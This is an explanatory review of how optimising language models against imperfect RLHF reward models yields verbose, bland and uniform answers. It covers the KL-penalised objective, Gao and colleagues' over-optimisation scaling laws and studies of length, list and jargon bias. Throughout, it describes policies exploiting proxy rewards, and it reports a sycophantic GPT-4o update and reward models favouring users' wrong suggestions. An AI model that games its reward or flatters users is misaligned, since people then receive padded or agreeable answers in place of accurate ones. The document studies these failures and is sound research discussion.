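# Verbose and uniform outputs from optimising imperfect reward models

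## Reward models, proxies and what counts as verbose or bland

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Raters compare answers in pairs, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that when OpenAI applied RLHF to its GPT-3 models, raters preferred the output of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of an ordinary GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. But models trained this way also tend to write three paragraphs where a line would do, and to give much the same general-purpose answer however many times someone asks the same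 question.

A reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for how good an answer is for the person who asked, which nobody can measure directly. Some developers now get comparisons of answers from another language model instead of from people, and for mathematics and code they often use programs that check the final result. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat all of these as lossy compressions of the real aim, which reduce truthfulness, tone, completeness and much else to one number.

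### One prompt through the pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues illustrate what OpenAI's customers typed with the prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career."

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good answers to many prompts, and the developer trains a pretrained model to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts and a team of 40 contractors. The resulting model answers requests, whereas the pretrained model might only have continued the text. It later serves as the reference model, against which the developer measures how far later training has moved the model.

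The fine-tuned model then produces more than one answer to the same prompt. Suppose answer A lists five suggestions in five lines, and answer B gives the same five with a paragraph on each and an encouraging close. If a rater picks B, the label records only that choice, not the reason for it. The rater may have wanted the detail, liked the tone, or assumed, without reading to the end, that the longer answer was more careful.

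To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives each answer a hidden score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them, and a score of zero has no special meaning.

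The reward model is itself a language model, with a final layer that outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. The developer adjusts its weights to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen over rejected). The model can then score answers that no rater has seen. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put the accuracy of such models on unseen comparisons at 60 to 75 per cent at best. Part of the shortfall arises because raters disagree with one another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which describes an earlier OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, found that the project's researchers agreed with one another on only 73 per cent of comparisons.

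What remains is to raise the score. The model in training goes by the name of the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. Three ways of optimising it recur in the literature:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and many small updates raise the probability of whatever scored well.
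- Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone. The policy writes n answers and the user receives the one with the highest score.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, skips the separate reward model. It adjusts the policy on the comparisons themselves, using the policy's own probabilities, relative to the reference model's, as an implicit reward.

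### The objective and its solution

Developers who use PPO rarely maximise the reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π₀ the reference model. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of answers drawn from the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the policy favours answers the reference model would rarely give. The weight β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised, so a small β means strong optimisation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, includes this penalty, with β either constant or adjusted during training to hold the divergence at a chosen value.

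The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = (1 / Z(x)) · π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. For a single prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution on the right-hand side. The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the policy maximises the objective by matching that distribution, which makes the divergence zero.

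The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by an exponential of the reward. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely under the reference model and B scores one point higher. With β at 1, the trained policy gives B 2.7 times as often as A. B then makes up 73 per cent of the two answers, which is also how often raters would choose it over A under the Bradley–Terry model. With β at 0.25, the ratio is about 55 to 1. An answer with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability after training, whatever its reward, and two answers with equal rewards keep the same ratio of probabilities as in the reference model.

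Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to those the reward model was trained on. The loss of variety would be a concern even if every score were right, whereas staying close to the training answers guards against errors in the scores.

### Over-optimisation

Because the reward model's scores contain errors, they typically climb steadily during training while true quality rises for a time, levels off and then falls. Over-optimisation means continuing to optimise this proxy past the point where quality starts to fall. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh ones from the same task. An over-optimised policy gets better at earning reward even on fresh prompts,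 but the reward no longer tracks what the developer cares about.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), at OpenAI, established this account experimentally in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work of Ouyang and colleagues. They called this the "gold" model and treated its scores as correct by definition. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. The team used those labels to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

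The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for PPO, where a and b are fitted constants (renamed here because the paper's letters clash with the β of the penalty). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value by d = a/b. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score declined later and more gently. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did little better than chance. The best-of-n formula deserves some trust because the team chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

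Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where patterns that used to hold no longer do. Random error alone would make the gold curve flatten but never turn down. If the proxy equals the truth plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high scorers partly selects for luck, so each extra point of proxy score brings less than a point of real quality, but still some. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model may score length itself and keep doing so well past the point where more words help. They added in a footnote that this was a real problem, and that in other experiments they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

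The gold judge was an imperfect stand-in for people. One of the paper's samples applies best-of-n to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the winning answer was a sponge. At n = 100, it was a rambling description of a tornado, which the gold judge scored much lower. At n = 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold judge scored above the sponge, though a person would not. The experiment therefore measures the gap between a reward model and its judge, but not the gap between the judge and what a reader needs, as the paper acknowledges in its discussion of limitations. The gold curves would not reveal any preference for padding among the raters themselves.

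Later work has found the same rise and fall in quality. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with openly available models and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. Single reward models still over-optimised. A KL penalty with β at 0.2 prevented the decline but substantially lowered final quality, whereas a conservative combination of five reward models prevented it with β at only 0.01 and no notable loss. Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance. The two results can be reconciled, since a penalty heavy enough to stop the policy before quality falls will also forgo some of the earlier gain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds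 over-optimisation in DPO and related methods too, and fits Gao's PPO curve to models trained with them, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score.

Adding more labelled comparisons improves results, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and raised the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, a quantity that increases by only 40 per cent over that range. For their smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fits about equally well, so the exact form of the relationship is less certain than the slow growth. They selected and reweighted sampled answers without training a policy, and used no human raters.

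Outside the laboratory, developers have no gold curve to check. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed almost anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Lambert recounts that the offline benchmarks had looked good and that test users had preferred the new version, although a few expert testers thought it felt off.

### Three faults that are easy to confuse

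Complaints about over-optimised models often group several faults together. Lambert and Calandra, for example, list verbosity, self-doubt, refusals, hedging and repeated phrases as signs of one underlying problem. They may be right, but a proposed cause is hard to test without specifying which fault it should produce.

Verbosity is length that adds nothing the reader needs, so a long answer isn't necessarily verbose. The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained wrote longer summaries than the human-written ones they were compared with. Correcting for length lowered the rate at which raters preferred the models' summaries by about 5 percentage points, but raters still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65 per cent of the time. Stiennon and colleagues note that the right length depends on how much coverage a reader wants. Verbosity also differs from length bias, which is the tendency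 of a person or model scoring answers to give a longer one a higher score when the content is the same.

Uniformity is low variety among answers, and it can appear in three places. Within one prompt, a model asked the career question a hundred times gives nearly the same five ideas each time. Across prompts, a model uses the same opening sentence, numbered list and cheerful ending whether the user wants career advice or a story about a bear at the beach. Across models, assistants from different companies all suggest the same five ideas. Each kind of uniformity can occur without the others. A model may give new ideas on every attempt but always in the same format, and two models may each repeat their own answers while disagreeing with each other. Uniformity isn't always bad, since a model should answer Paris every time it is asked for the capital of France.

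Blandness is generic content or style that would fit many prompts and takes no distinctive position. Unlike blandness, uniformity can only describe a set of answers, not a single one.

A model's answers to the career prompt can be bland, uniform or verbose without having the other two faults. "Set goals, learn a skill, find a mentor, rest more, talk to your manager" is only fourteen words long, with little to cut, but it would suit nearly anyone in nearly any job, so it is bland without being verbose. If the next attempt gives five different commonplaces, the set is bland without being uniform. Another model might give the same five specific ideas on every attempt, in a line each, such as spending a week answering customer complaints. Its answers would be uniform but neither verbose nor bland. A third model could be verbose but neither bland nor uniform if it made fresh, odd, specific suggestions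 on each attempt but also restated the question, explained why enthusiasm matters and summarised the list at the end.

A measure of verbosity, blandness or uniformity is a poor guide to the other two. Word counts do not detect blandness, and a model's answers may get shorter without becoming more varied.

### What developers noticed, and what could cause it

Developers noticed the length problem almost immediately. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the mistakes their models still made. That November, when it introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) wrote that the model was "often excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases, such as reminders that it was a language model trained by OpenAI.

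In the note, OpenAI blamed two things: trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and "well-known over-optimization issues", which come from training against an imperfect proxy. These call for different remedies. If trainers like long answers, a more accurate reward model will make the verbosity worse. OpenAI gave no measurements of how much each cause contributed. For over-optimisation it cited Stiennon and colleagues, who had worked on summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Gao and colleagues, whose remark about over-long answers came from other experiments. The explanation was a reasonable guess by people close to the system, but it did not address variety beyond the repeated phrases.

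Adding variety to the question brings in further suspects. Four causes are worth separating:

1. Raters may like such answers. People, or the automated judges that replace them, may prefer longer or more familiar text, and an accurate reward model would pass that preference on.
2. The reward model may learn something the raters never meant. Length, formatting or a stock phrase may have accompanied good answers in the training comparisons and so earned a score of its own.
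3. The optimiser may narrow the output even when every score is correct. With a small β, the exponential in the solution turns a slight difference in reward into a large difference in probability.
4. Pooling may favour the inoffensive. OpenAI fitted one reward model to the choices of dozens of contractors as though a single person had made them all, and where tastes differ the highest average score may go to an answer that nobody minds and nobody would have picked.

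Only pooling, by definition, needs more than one rater. The gold judge used by Gao and colleagues was in effect a single, perfectly consistent rater, and output quality as measured by that judge still fell once optimisation went far enough.

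## Why reward models score longer answers higher

A reward model that gives long answers high scores may be wrong about them, or it may accurately reflect what raters like. Work on length bias involves three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Raters prefer longer answers.
- Longer answers are often better, because they hold more of what the reader asked for.
- Reward models overstate length, giving it more credit than the raters' choices or the quality of the answers would justify.

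Of the three explanations, only overstatement, in which the reward model gives length more credit than it deserves, is a fault of the reward model itself. It is also the hardest to demonstrate, because someone must first establish how much credit length deserves.

### From a weak tendency in the labels to a strong one in the scores

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from Llama-7B, a small open language model, on three public collections of comparisons. In WebGPT, people compared pairs of long answers to open questions. Stack pairs answers from the technical forum StackExchange and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. RLCD has no raters. A language model wrote both answers and was told to make one of them unhelpful.

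| Collection | Longer answer is the preferred one | Reward model picks the preferred one | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in the first two columns. The last column shows the correlation between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

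Labels that only weakly favour longer answers can produce scores that correlate strongly with length, because the percentages and the correlations measure different things. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55.7 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a lead of only 0.23 points. If a reward model learned only to add a tiny amount for each extra word, its scores would barely differ between answers, yet they would correlate perfectly with length. A high correlation can therefore arise even when raters only slightly prefer longer answers, if the reward model has learned little else.

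The WebGPT figures fit that description. The reward model was right less than six percentage points more often than the rule "choose the longer answer", and about half the variation in its scores for a given prompt (0.72 squared) was associated with length. The RLCD figures fit it less well, because that reward model was right 80 per cent of the time. It may have learned to recognise deliberately unhelpful answers, which would help little in ranking eight ordinary attempts.

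Singhal and colleagues then examined how the reward models learned to favour longer answers. For every training pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score and averaged the result over several passes through the data, leaving out the first. A large positive average means the model was confidently right about the pair, and a large negative one means it was confidently wrong. Most pairs stayed near zero, so the model had hardly learned to tell the two answers apart. When the team grouped the pairs by this average, the share in which the longer answer was preferred rose steadily with it. In the overwhelming majority of the confident errors, the model had scored the longer answer higher when the shorter one was labelled as preferred. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, the only dataset that people had labelled for the purpose.

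A plausible explanation is that length is easier to learn than most other reasons for a choice. One rater rejects an answer for a factual error and another for its tone. Each of these reasons appears in a small share of the pairs and takes some understanding to detect, while length differs in nearly every pair. Training favours anything that predicts the labels slightly better than chance, and a small model may learn little else that does so reliably. But an imbalance in the labels can't be the whole cause, because the correlation only fell to 0.62 when the team evened out the lengths in RLCD.

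More labels of the same kind may not help either. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious if the true reward doesn't depend on it, on average, once the prompt and every other feature on a chosen list are fixed. They point out that many different reward functions explain the same set of choices, however large, so the labels can leave open whether a feature is spurious or matters in its own right. In Gao and colleagues' hypothetical case, where longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model that counts words predicts the labels as accurately as one that measures quality.

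### The objection that length carries information

Calling this a bias assumes that extra length deserves little credit. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, dispute the assumption. They propose that the quality an evaluator sees in an answer has two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the evaluator would accept the answer. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition not on length. Information mass is the conditional entropy of the answer given the prompt, which is roughly how much information the answer adds to what the prompt already contains. On this account, evaluators prefer longer answers because they usually contain more information, not because of length itself.

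In a test of this idea, GPT-4 answered the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set, in several styles. It then judged each version against its own ordinary answers, so a win rate of 50 per cent means a draw. Answers pasted three times, which were longer but contained no extra information, won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, although their information mass was about the same as the ordinary answers'. Answers to a prompt that asked for thorough coverage won more than half the time, while concise answers lost.

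Human judges also preferred the detailed answers to the ordinary ones, choosing them in 61.6 per cent of comparisons, but chose the concise answers in only 10.8 per cent. Concise answers won 29.6 per cent of the time against answers of similar length, so they did worse partly because they were being compared with longer ones. Hu and colleagues also ran ten commonly used reward models on the same material and found that the detailed answers scored highest and the concise ones lowest. They call this length bias, but people ranked the answers in the same order, so the ranking alone doesn't show that the reward models were wrong.

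The decomposition is loose because it adds a probability to an entropy, which have no common scale. When a padded answer loses despite its information mass, one can also always attribute the loss to low desirability. Pasting an answer three times is an extreme case that any judge would notice, and the experiments don't isolate the restated questions and closing summaries that users complain about. They do show that length alone isn't enough to win, and that people often want more than a concise answer gives them.

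In some material, length predicts quality better than human judges do. *JudgmentBench* (2026) contains pairs of outputs made to differ in quality. The longer output was the better one in 99.3 per cent of pairs, while human judges picked the better one 66.9 per cent of the time. The researchers later asked returning annotators to judge the pairs again with the length difference reversed, but concluded that even this could not separate length bias from the annotators' response to substance. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents a method for removing the influence of length on rewards, acknowledges that people often favour detail and that the true correlation between length and preference may not be zero.

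Length can also be a poor guide to quality where mistakes could cause serious harm. In the clinical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with safety-critical measures of quality. How much a reward model should favour length therefore depends on the task, and a model trained on everyday questions may favour length just as much in medical answers.

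### How much raters like length

Two recent studies estimate the preference from large sets of human choices. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses about 115,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The votes date from summer 2024 and from April to July 2025. The study models each vote as a function of the accuracy of the answers (which another language model scored from 0 to 10), the models that wrote them, and thirteen features of the text.

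If two answers are otherwise equal, these voters prefer the longer one 60 per cent of the time when it is one standard deviation longer on a logarithmic scale. They prefer a perfectly accurate answer to one with an accuracy score of 7 in 57 per cent of cases, and an answer that scores 7 to one that scores 3 in 73 per cent. That difference in length therefore affects their votes slightly more than a minor lapse in accuracy, but much less than a serious one.

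*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people from many countries rated 29,347 answers by 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with 5.56 more points, the strongest association of the twelve features measured. Relevance to the prompt came next, at 3.69 points. The association with length was weaker, at 1.84 points, in later turns, where both answers came from the same model. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with 530 of the original participants, found that each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of an answer being chosen. By contrast, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest preference for longer answers in its data.

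In their written comments, 24 per cent of PRISM participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7 per cent for shorter ones. The automatic coding behind these figures detected only about a fifth of such requests, so the true shares are probably higher, but it missed both kinds at a similar rate. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, which suggests that the ratings reflect real differences in taste.

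Half the answers in PRISM had 57 words or fewer, so wanting a longer one isn't a wish for verbosity. In the Arena data, the average answer was 800 tokens long, and voters still tended to prefer longer ones. Neither estimate isolates length bias in the strict sense, which is a preference for longer answers when content is held fixed. The Arena study controls for accuracy but not for completeness, so its 60 per cent figure combines a preference for detail with any preference for length itself. PRISM participants saw longer answers as more factual and informative, but Chen and colleagues had no independent check on whether they were.

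The preference for longer answers is also widespread. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that only 9 per cent of users prefer shorter ones. If that is right, training on a single user's labels would usually leave the length preference in place. But the researchers couldn't link most Arena users' votes over time, so some of the apparent differences between users may be changes in one user's mood or task.

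### Current reward models and the penalty for length

The reward models of 2023 are a poor guide to current ones, partly because developers have since curated the training data to remove the preference for verbose answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five publicly available reward models on grade-school mathematics, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. Four were recent and near the top of the public rankings. The fifth dates from 2023 and is built on DeBERTa, an older type of language model.

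For each problem, the team collected a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477 words). They then measured how often each reward model scored each correct version above the incorrect solution. If length made no difference, the two rates would be the same.

| Reward model | Correct and concise beats incorrect | Correct and verbose beats incorrect |
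|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa shows the classic bias towards longer answers. It did not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of about the same length, and scored the correct one higher only when it was much longer. The four newer models show the opposite tendency, and the correct solution lost between 7.5 and 25 points when it was made verbose. Scoring a padded solution to a school maths problem lower is defensible, since the extra words add nothing the reader needs. However, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a wrong answer above the padded correct one 44 per cent of the time, which is not defensible. The rewriting may account for some of the drop, because a language model that triples the length of a solution can also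 introduce mistakes or awkward phrasing.

Among answers to the same prompt, length now explains little of the score. Fein and colleagues took 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and found correlations between length and score of −0.06 to 0.13 for the newer models and 0.17 for DeBERTa. Singhal and colleagues had found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72, but they used different prompts and answers, and each of their reward models was trained on a single narrow dataset. When Fein and colleagues pooled answers across prompts in another test set, the newer models still showed correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. Pooling mixes questions that need long answers with questions that don't, whereas optimisation compares answers to one prompt at a time, so the within-prompt correlations matter more here.

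*PIKA* (2025) also suggests that reward models favour longer answers. It used a reward model to choose among five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The model picked the longest candidate 30.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance, but its choices were on average only 7.5 per cent longer than the answers it rejected.

The claim that reward models mostly measure length is therefore out of date for the best open models. Reward models now differ in whether they wrongly favour longer or shorter answers, so developers have to test each one. Large companies seldom publish the reward models behind their assistants, so it is unknown whether the same is true of those.

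### Lists, jargon, vagueness and other surface features

Reward models can detect other properties besides length without judging the content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites excludes any general effect of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the study used their majority verdict as the standard for assessing four open reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

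Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 per cent of the time. They preferred the list version in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but most people also preferred lists, and the models disagreed with the majority on this feature only about 15 per cent of the time. The models had a weaker preference for length, choosing the more verbose version in 60.1 per cent of pairs. The length test is less clean than the others because the longer answer can also add content. In the paper's example, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommended duration and a remark about stress hormones.

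The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs, which is worse than chance. Vagueness here means making many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones, as in an answer that says exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". This is close to blandness, which suggests that a reward model can score bland answers higher even when its raters would have rejected them. The evidence is narrow, because most of the questions in the vagueness test were about research on language processing, where readers have particular reason to want specifics.

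Here too, the preference in the training labels was milder than the one the reward models learned. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one answer used jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time, a preference about as slight as the one for longer answers in WebGPT. For lists, the figure was 65.5 per cent. On the rewritten pairs, people mildly disliked the exaggerated features that the reward models favoured. The presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with reward model preference.

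Reward models' other preferences could affect tone as well as length. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the rate at which reward models preferred them to wrong ones fell by 22.6 points on average. These models would therefore not reward the hedging in the "long hedging answers" that Ouyang and colleagues complained of in 2022. In the same tests, the reward models often favoured a user's wrong suggestion, even on questions they could otherwise get right, at rates from 24 per cent for the best model to 63 per cent for DeBERTa.

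The team also tested whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. To separate a preference for one model's style from a preference for familiar text in general, they compared how likely an answer was under that model with how likely it was under a panel of others. The average correlation with reward was only about 0.1, but all five reward models favoured text typical of the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Developers who train with different reward models could therefore still push their assistants towards one style, though even the highest correlation accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation in how the reward model ranks answers.

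## How optimisation turns a small length preference into long answers

Singhal and colleagues studied three collections of comparisons that favour longer answers only slightly. When they trained a policy on one of them, WebGPT, its answers became more than twice as long. Writing more improves the training objective as long as the extra reward exceeds the extra KL penalty, and nothing in the objective ties the length of the policy's answers to how often raters chose the longer answer.

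### From 100 tokens to 260

Suppose the lengths of the reference model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution, with a mean μ of 100 tokens and a standard deviation σ of 40, and each extra token adds a = 0.01 points of reward. Two answers from the reference model differ by about 45 tokens on average, which is worth 0.45 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who chose according to this reward would pick the longer of two answers that far apart about 61 per cent of the time, which would not seem like a strong bias.

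The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β). The probability of an answer of L tokens is then proportional to

exp(−(L − μ)² / 2σ²) · exp(aL / β)

Completing the square in the exponent gives another normal distribution, with the same standard deviation and a mean of

μ + aσ² / β

With β at 0.1, the new mean is 100 + 0.01 × 1,600 / 0.1 = 260 tokens, which is four standard deviations above the old mean. The reference model would write an answer at least that long about once in 30,000 attempts.

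The penalty allows this drift because it grows with the square of the shift, while the reward grows in proportion to it. The first extra tokens therefore add almost no penalty. At 260 tokens, one more token would add as much penalty as reward, so the drift stops. By then the average reward has risen by 1.6 points, and the penalty offsets 0.8 of that gain.

The drift depends on β as well as on the rater. The mean length would be 116 tokens with β at 1 and 420 with β at 0.05. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so two reward models that rank all answers identically can still lead to answers of different lengths. The spread of the reference model's answers matters even more, since doubling σ quadruples the drift. The formula doesn't include the number of raters.

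### Why rewarding quality doesn't stop the drift

Real reward models score more than length. Let the reward be aL + q, where q scores quality, and suppose that q is independent of length among the reference model's answers. The exponential then splits into two factors, exp(aL/β) and exp(q/β). Every length has the same mix of good and bad answers, so the second factor multiplies the total probability of each length by the same amount and cancels out of the distribution of lengths. The policy writes better answers, but their mean length is still 260 tokens. Improving the quality score would make the answers better without shortening them.

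Quality affects the drift only if it is related to length. When reward and length are jointly normal, the mean length moves by their covariance divided by β. If quality falls by 0.004 points per token, reward rises by a net 0.006 points per token and the mean length rises only to 196. If quality falls by 0.01, the mean stays at 100. If quality rises with length, the drift is larger, and part of it is an improvement.

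The covariance also shows why a weak correlation between reward and length can still make answers much longer. Fein and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.13 in recent reward models when they compared answers to the same prompt. If the correlation is 0.1 and rewards have a standard deviation of one point, the mean length would rise by one standard deviation of length with β at 0.1, and by five with β at 0.02, the value Lamparth and colleagues used in their training runs.

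This result also assumes that the reward keeps rising at lengths that were rare in the training comparisons, where the reward model has little data. If the reward stopped rising at 150 tokens, the mean would settle near 158. It also assumes that lengths follow a normal distribution, in which very long answers are extremely rare. Real lengths are more skewed. In a collection of dialogues that Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, the preferred answers had a mean of 80 tokens but a median of 57. With β at 0.1, the exponential of the reward grows by a factor of 2.7 every 10 tokens. If long answers became rarer by that factor only every 40 tokens, the weight on an answer would keep increasing with its length, and only a cap on length would stop the growth.

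The formula also describes the ideal policy, which real training may not reach.

### What PPO did in 2023

Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-7B policies with PPO against their three reward models, with β set to 0.04. To measure how much of the reward increase came from length, they grouped the answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide. They calculated the rise in average reward within each bucket, then averaged these rises, weighting each by the number of answers in its bucket. Dividing this average by the overall rise in reward gives the share of the gain that did not come from answers getting longer.

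| Collection | Mean length before | Mean length after | Rise in reward | Rise at equal length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the improvement came from longer answers, and only 2 per cent came from other changes. The 2 per cent figure is unreliable because few of the new answers were as short as the old ones, which left little to compare at the same length. With β at 0.12, which kept the lengths closer together, the share that did not come from length was 15 per cent for WebGPT, 57 per cent for Stack and 19 per cent for RLCD. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already near the length limit before training.

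These shares can include reward for useful content as well as padding. If a policy adds a relevant fact, the answer moves to a longer bucket, and the method attributes the extra reward to length. The published samples include both useful and useless additions. When asked which mixture a strong magnet will separate, the original WebGPT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added a paragraph about the other options. It also expanded a one-sentence answer about why adults don't roll out of bed into a paragraph, which ended by saying it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

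The runs with the higher β also roughly test the formula, which predicts that tripling β will cut the drift to a third. On WebGPT the increase fell from 130 tokens to 20, a larger drop than predicted. On RLCD it didn't fall, and answers averaged 97 tokens instead of 94. The formula explains why a slight preference can have a large effect, but it doesn't predict the outcome of a particular run.

PPO did not lengthen answers when Singhal and colleagues used a reward model trained on judgements of harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the safest reply. That model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length.

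### A reward for length alone

The team then replaced the reward model with a simple formula that gave an answer more reward the closer it came to a target length. The targets were longer than the starting model's average: 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's language models, compared the results with the starting model's answers on 500 prompts per collection.

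| Collection | Ordinary PPO: win rate (length) | Length-only PPO: win rate (length) | Longest of eight: win rate (length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the reward models, and differences of one or two points are within the sampling error for 500 prompts. But these judges may favour longer answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. If so, a policy trained to write more would win whether or not its answers had improved.

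The last column of the table helps to assess that objection. For this comparison, the team trained nothing, but drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than the length-only policy's but won only about half the time. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training also produced longer answers on those two collections, and these won 53 and 51 per cent of the time. The judges were therefore not simply choosing the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages rambling and repetition, so the policy learns to reach the target by describing more. No human judges took part, so the results don't show whether people would value the extra description. On WebGPT, training with the learned reward model produced answers almost twice as long as the length-only policy's, with no detectable gain in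 win rate with these judges.

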